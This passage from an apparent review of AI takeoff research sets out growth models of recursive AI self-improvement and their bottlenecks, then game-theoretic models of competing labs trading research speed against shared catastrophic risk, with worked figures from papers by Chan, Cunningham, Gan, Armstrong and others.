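| ***r* = 1** (λ = 1) | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| ***r* = 1.5** (λ = 1.5) | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 months |

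In the first case, software still keeps improving, but ever more slowly. In the last case, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and the equation then gives infinitely good software. This is *hyperbolic growth*, the mathematical idea behind talk of a technological singularity. Real software cannot become infinitely good. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that natural systems usually run into limits long before that point, so growth bends into an S-shaped curve. But nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow for AI research.

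Steady progress could make AI far more capable within a decade, even if *r* never exceeded 1. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase the effective compute used for AI about tenfold every year.

### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

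Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. To reach ten times its original pace, software has to double about 8.5 times. For the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. They round up to nine doublings, and the total is:

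4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So about a year and a half after full automation, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does now. If the equation held without limit, progress would become infinite less than two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, so the tenfold result depends on *r* staying high until software is several hundred times better than at the start.

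The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in research labour when AI takes over the research. This is probably sensible, because with a λ of 1.40, a workforce that grew a thousandfold overnight would make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is hard to believe. The paper notes that economists have tested these equations mostly on industries growing by a few percent a year.

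A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

Other problems affect the estimates of *r* directly. Compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments and training runs, which would make the estimates too high. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Treating an AI's intelligence as equivalent to extra staff would also make them too low if no number of mediocre researchers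 can replace one brilliant one.

The meaning of "software quality" (*A*) is also unclear. The workforce grows in proportion to *A* if better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, but existing estimates measure the reduction in compute needed to train it. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth.

### Compute, data and other bottlenecks

The simple equation covers only labour and difficulty. At least four other things could slow the loop.

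#### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would. Experiments already use most of the available compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. If useful experiments can stay small, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers cannot make up for the shortage, and the data suggest that software alone could not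 produce an intelligence explosion.

More efficient software does not remove this second problem. An algorithm that halves the cost of an experiment also halves the cost of training, so companies can train larger models for the same money. If experiments must grow in proportion to those models, each experiment costs as much as before.

Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might get better at extrapolating.

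Some algorithms may also be useful only with more compute. The transformer, for example, improves large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability depends on compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect without more compute. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for why algorithms help large models more, which is that companies expected their compute to keep growing and so looked for algorithms that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, companies might look for different ones.

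#### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether it works better. It is less suited to biology, where feedback from experiments is slow and expensive.

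Self-improvement could accelerate only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities an AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Because self-improvement requires only the first kind, AI could become much better at mathematics, coding and its own development while improving slowly at work where success is harder to check.

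Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that learning methods transfer even when trained models do not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks that mastered each game. An AI in a data centre might invent a way to learn from very few examples, and people could apply it to work in the outside world. This is a reasonable argument that a narrow acceleration could spread, but it assumes that such a method exists and that AI can find it without much outside data.

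#### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The same limit can apply inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Some components also have their own ceilings. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise says that engineers have to redo optimisations for a particular chip or model size whenever the equipment changes, but that these gains never add up to endless exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect *growth spurts*, in which AI accelerates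 one part of development until another part limits overall progress.

A spurt of progress could last longer if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but nobody has data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long.

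#### Long training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a company has. If each round of improvement needed a new run of that length, a company could complete only about four rounds a year.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of AI self-improvement its *generation time*. He shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Most economic models omit generation time because they treat progress as continuous. Ord also finds a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Even with a fixed generation time, each new model could be a bigger advance than the last.

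Developers can shorten the self-improvement loop by updating an existing model many times without redoing its main training, and by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability with a shorter training run. There is no direct evidence on how far this can go. Training time seems more likely to limit how abrupt an intelligence explosion is than to rule one out.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

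Chan and colleagues' calculation begins once AI has fully taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues study the present, when AI does only part of the work, and ask whether improvements in AI are already enough to make progress speed up with no growth in staff or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, which requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

One is the return to research, which is the same *r* as before except that research effort now includes compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and compute for experiments. Another is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate the effect at 6.5, which means that doubling training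 efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

The remaining number is how much more research gets done when the AI improves, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

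They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

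Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and faster coding does not speed up all parts of research equally. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Early language models barely helped with research and the latest ones help a great deal, so the gain per point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

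The threshold also depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the return to research would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same survey would suggest that acceleration had already begun.

Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 for the return to research, *r*, is also hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' figures. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* should be lower when it counts only labour than when it also counts compute. Yet their labour-only estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, are higher than the value Cunningham and colleagues use for labour and compute together. The two papers measure progress and effort differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but at least one of the numbers is probably a poor guide to what would happen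 after full automation.

Both calculations hold compute fixed, but better models bring in revenue and investment that companies use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show how this economic loop adds to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak to cause acceleration. They have not yet estimated the economic loop's effect, because that would require estimating five more quantities, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

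### Lambert's and Naam's objections

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because friction builds up as companies use more agents and compute. He still accepts that AI is improving itself and expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

Lambert's most concrete worry is that AI automates too narrow a part of research. An agent can keep adjusting a training program until a single score improves, but people do not always find a model with a better score more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of models, caused excitement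 during his doctorate but never changed his job.

Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help much. He says a researcher gets a lot out of three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. In the growth equation this would mean a low λ, which makes it one of the more damaging objections to a calculation that uses 1.40. The objection is weaker where it depends on human managers, since AI could do some of the managing. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, but gives no evidence. Finally, he argues that executives will always decide how to divide billions of dollars of compute, though he expects this to slow progress only slightly.

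*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples on the lower branches and leaves the higher ones to people. Its output may look spectacular at first and then stop. Its overall contribution depends on how high it can reach and whether new low branches keep growing.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, goes further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

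Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Much depends on how accurate people's reports of their own productivity are. Cunningham and colleagues cite another survey in which technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. If those gains had built up over the same 16 points, each point would raise productivity by only 2% to 4%, and the loop would need to be about three and a half to seven times stronger. That is close to Naam's range, although not all of those workers were using AI to do AI research.

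In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's other arguments, which are that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, that progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating. METR disputes the last argument, because it concluded in November 2026 that AI probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's data describe what AI can do now, so they are little evidence of what would happen after full automation.

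Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01 also means that ideas get harder to find, but progress in their model still accelerates because AI adds researchers faster than the difficulty rises.

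The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that persistence and connections between distant fields help in AI research, as they do in mathematics, and that computers can check results in both. He adds that AIs already work about ten times as fast as humans.

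AI's work in mathematics is good evidence against the idea that it can only polish what people have already found. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's main point, because a computer can check a proof completely, but finding out whether a model is better all round may take weeks of use. Some AI research does have a quick and reliable score, such as the cost of training a model to a fixed standard, and Patel is most convincing about that kind of work. But Cunningham and Shetty's robot would also find most of its low apples, the easy improvements, there, and some improvements in that work have obvious limits. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees with the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

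### The missing measurements

Small changes in *r* greatly affect the speed of takeoff. The table below repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation for their average and for the highest and lowest central estimates, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| *r* | Time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31 months | about 90,000-fold |
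| 1.39 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 9 months | about 13-fold |

The right-hand column may matter as much as the middle one. A 13-fold improvement in software is easy to imagine, since it would take about a year and a half at the historical rate. Nobody knows whether software can become 90,000 times better on roughly fixed hardware. If it cannot, an *r* of 1.2 would produce a milder acceleration that ended before reaching the tenfold mark.

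Whether *r* exceeds 1 matters less than it might seem. With *r* at 0.9, progress would take about five years to slow to half its original pace, and by then software would be nearly a thousand times better. That could be harder to prepare for than a long wait followed by an *r* of 1.2.

Every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, they would all double. Estimates of past progress vary by more than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues list figures for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold (a doubling time of about 20 months) for the main training of small models to 10-fold (about 3.5 months) for all kinds of improvement together. They also say that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

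AI companies hold most of the information that would narrow these ranges. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems to do research, as opposed to paying staff or testing new models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the share itself.

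Outsiders can measure some of AI's ability to improve itself. Researchers at METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI agents at improving a piece of software. They tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A rising horizon would show that AI can make harder improvements, though a contest with one small model and one score is much simpler than running a frontier laboratory.

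The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

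## Race models of developers under shared risk

Growth models describe how fast AI research could go, but its actual speed depends partly on what competing companies choose to do. Race models use game theory to study those choices. In these models, several developers compete for a prize, and a disaster caused by any one of them would hurt them all. Researchers usually solve such a model for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

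### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses only its safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its safety level, *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

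A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But one of the *n* teams has to win, so it already had a 1/*n* chance, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

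*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking risks. Enmity has the same effect. A high µ makes teams more careful, because skill then decides the race and skimping on precautions gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2.

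| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts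 the risk from 3% to about 1%.

The finding about information does not hold in every race model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is enough to decide the race.

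### Gan's model of a takeoff

The 2013 model has no takeoff, because each team makes a single choice and then the race is over. The economist Li Gan added one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from the Automated Coder, which can do all of a company's coding, to TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan took several key inputs, including the length of takeoff at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed most of the others.

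Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. Let *x* be the share that goes to capability research and *K* the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and it rises at this rate:

pace of *F* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Because of the square root, a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The factor φ(*F*) represents how much AI contributes to its own development. It grows tenfold over the takeoff, so progress speeds up even if *x* stays the same. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and three more to reach the top.

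The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Gan means by a catastrophe above all a loss of human control over AI. The equation is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace of *F*] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It accrues every month, whether or not the lab is making progress. The other term is the *step hazard*, the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Moving from one capability level to the next adds the same step hazard whether it takes a month or a year. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Labs devote 5% of their compute to safety. A year of this adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.

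Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.39.

A lab that devotes a constant share of its compute to research finishes after *T* months, where

e^(γ*T*) = 1 + √(*x*₀/*x*) × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1)

Here *x*₀ is the full-speed share of 50%, *T*₀ is the 18 months a takeoff lasts at that share, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γ*T*) equals 2^(*T*/12).

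Suppose a lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%. Then 2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 3.586, so *T* = 12 × log₂(3.586) = 22.1 months.

Halving research compute therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about four months. If pace were proportional to compute and compute never grew, the halving would make takeoff last 36 months. But pace scales with the square root of compute, so a lab with half the compute still works at 71% of its old pace, which alone reduces the 36 months to about 25. Growth in compute accounts for the rest of the difference, because a delayed lab reaches each stage later, when it has more compute. A rule that limits research shares has to be severe to delay the end of takeoff by much.

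### What each lab counts

A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. If none happens, each lab keeps a basic value as a business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all three are level.

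A lab that delays for another month loses 0.25% of its expected value because money is worth less later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall, for a total of 2.75%. Delaying also reduces the hazard, but each lab's systems account for only a third of the total, so a lab that waits alone removes a third as much hazard as three labs waiting together. It will delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut total hazard by at least 0.083.

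If one rule binds all three labs, they arrive together and no lab's odds change. They then gain from waiting another month if it cuts total hazard by more than 0.0025. The threshold is 33 times higher for a lab in a race, even though every lab knows the danger exactly and would lose everything in a catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the risk of shared catastrophe has no effect on any racer's decision, and the fear of coming second determines the pace. Labs in Gan's model do respond to the danger, but weakly.

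### Racing compared with a common rule

The table gives Gan's main results. In the row for a common rule, every lab uses the research share that maximises the labs' combined expected value.

| | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
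| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 5.8% applies when labs spend 5% of their compute on safety and full speed carries a 75% risk. If every lab had to spend 25% on safety, the risk would be 4.1% under a common rule and 53.6% in a race. The risk in a race stays high partly because labs respond to the extra safety by raising their research share to 75%. If full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%.

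A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, and the takeoff ends after 69 months only because compute has by then grown almost 3,000-fold. The chip industry may not be able to supply that much. Most of the extra time comes at the beginning. By the formula for *T*, labs under the common rule take about 64 months to get halfway up the capability scale and less than five to cover the second half. Society would have years to adapt to systems not far above the Automated Coder, but hardly more time than in a race to adapt to the most capable ones. A rule that tightened as AI improved could spread the time differently, but Gan considers only constant shares.

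The 12-month limit reflects the worry that a foreign rival could overtake labs that wait longer. The limit removes most of the benefit, because the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

The effect of a year's delay depends greatly on how labs use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a single regulated lab that puts all its compute into safety research for a year before following the full-speed path. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the baseline. Customers lose all the service they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of its value over five years.

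The labs race because each one wants the prize and ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. If speed did not affect who wins the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, it would fall to 33%. Either change alone removes most of the risk because the two causes multiply each other. Gan attributes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule to the prize when its effect is removed first, 39% when it is removed second, and 65% on average. Only the average is a fair summary, and it falls to 44% if full speed carries a 25% risk.

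### One careful lab, more labs and open research

Suppose one lab adopts the common rule's share of 0.06% by itself. Its two rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, and by the arrival formula they finish after about 20 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. With a milder limit, that fraction is only slightly larger. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

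When one lab slows down, its rivals' chances of winning improve. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the basic value of each business. If the prize is relatively large, they slow down a little too, and if it is small, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these two cases, so rivals ignore a small amount of restraint and respond only to a large amount.

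Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making such a commitment credible is difficult. In Gan's model, a lab that has promised to keep to the common rule's share would always gain by breaking the promise.

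In both models, more competitors increase the danger, but for different reasons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, and dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Each lab then has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for less of the danger, so it races harder. This result depends partly on the assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same for any number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five in every case Gan tried.

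Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms put some of those resources into safety. Limiting compute could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Gan's model cannot reproduce this result, because it fixes the share of compute that labs devote to safety.

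Fully open research would slow the labs in Gan's model as much as a common rule does. If every lab immediately published every capability finding, all would share one frontier and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also push every lab forward, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain. Companies would be very unlikely to publish so completely. Any delay in publication gives the discoverer a head start, and research that labs keep private brings the race back. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

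### When waiting adds danger

Slower development reduces risk only if people learn something useful in the meantime. In the hazard equation, delay adds months of state hazard, and it leaves the total step hazard unchanged unless safety knowledge grows. Gan finds that if labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would raise the risk at every research share, and even labs under a common rule would choose full speed.

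The balance also changes during the takeoff. The table compares the hazard added by a one-month pause with the hazard that a month of safety research removes from the rest of the takeoff, using Gan's fitted values in the equations. In this comparison, safety research stays at 5% of compute, and the lab resumes its original path after the pause.

| Where the pause begins | Hazard added by waiting a month | Later hazard removed |
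|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Halfway up the capability scale | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In this model, pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe early in the takeoff but increases it later. Waiting at the Automated Coder stage adds little risk because the system is not yet very dangerous, and the knowledge gained makes the rest of the takeoff safer. Three quarters of the way through, a more dangerous system is already in use and less of the takeoff remains to benefit. If safety research stopped during the pause, waiting would increase the risk at any stage. A year's pause at the halfway point would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 87%.

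This contradicts Bostrom's advice to save any pause until late. Gan's baseline leaves out the safety windfall Bostrom expects, because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. A pause at the three-quarter mark would break even only if safety research were then more than three times as productive as in the baseline. Research on the real system could well be that productive.

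A late pause looks better if either of two other assumptions is wrong. The first is that systems stay in use during the pause, although a lab could restrict them. The second is that the danger ends at TED-AI, so nothing researchers learn has any value after that.

In Gan's companion paper, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, also limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose a government wants to cap the monthly hazard at about 1% and delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without protection, the hazard from the last system before the end of takeoff would be about 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research and productivity at the baseline, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction about 17 months. The government has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If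 safety research is less than 57% as productive as the baseline assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

### How much the numbers depend on the inputs

The contrast between 18 and 69 months can easily mislead, because Gan assumed the 18 months, along with the 75% risk at full speed and the 50% research share. Gan then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing labs would pick exactly that share. The model calculates what a common rule would change if labs raced this fast, but it does not predict that they will.

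If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of the reward for speed makes labs choose the 50% share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more hazard and slowing down helps less. With an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay at the racing share removes 0.108 of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, extra knowledge removes about the same amount, but exposure adds 0.064.

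Gan also tried keeping the reward for speed at its original value. If takeoff would last 9 or 12 months with 50% of labs' compute going to research, labs put in 95% and finish in 7.0 or 9.4 months, respectively. If it would last 36 months, they put in 33% and take 39 months. Labs therefore have less reason to hold back when the technology allows a fast takeoff, and they also have less time to agree on a rule.

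The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk between 5% and 10%. Those answers are about AI development in general, which should be less dangerous than a takeoff at full speed, but they show that the baseline of 75% is high.

Some of the simplifications matter more for policy than for the fit. Each lab sets its research share once, so labs never react to one another during the takeoff. They also earn nothing from customers during that time, and the common rule reflects only the labs' own benefits and losses. The main result keeps the same direction under most of the changes Gan tried. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, for example, a common rule stretches it to 84 and lowers the risk from 75% to about 4%. But nobody has estimated the inputs from data, so the exact percentages are only illustrative.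 Gan also applies the model to a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it does not limit speed.

### Restraint without a regulator

Labs that can watch each other and respond might hold back without a binding rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety improves at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI is at or below the level that current safety methods can handle. Above that level, the danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

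The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown permanently, because either one would earn more by racing, no matter what the other did. If the risk is high, they can pace development to match safety, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

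In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. The firm would earn 0.3396 times its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing, and this 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster. It is also easier when firms are more patient, because the worst dangers of racing come later.

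This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which voluntary promises always fail because labs cannot respond when a rival breaks one. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can threaten to race if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate how dangerous AI is or how much firms gain from a lead, so their model does not show which of the three situations today's companies are in.

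The threat works only if firms find out soon enough that a rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop AI internally and reveal it only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead its rival can never close. In the middle range, where pacing depends on the threat, firms cannot sustain pacing if the delay exceeds a certain length. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it whatever the delay, though a race remains possible. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

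Information therefore has the opposite effect from the 2013 model, where a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. Here, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

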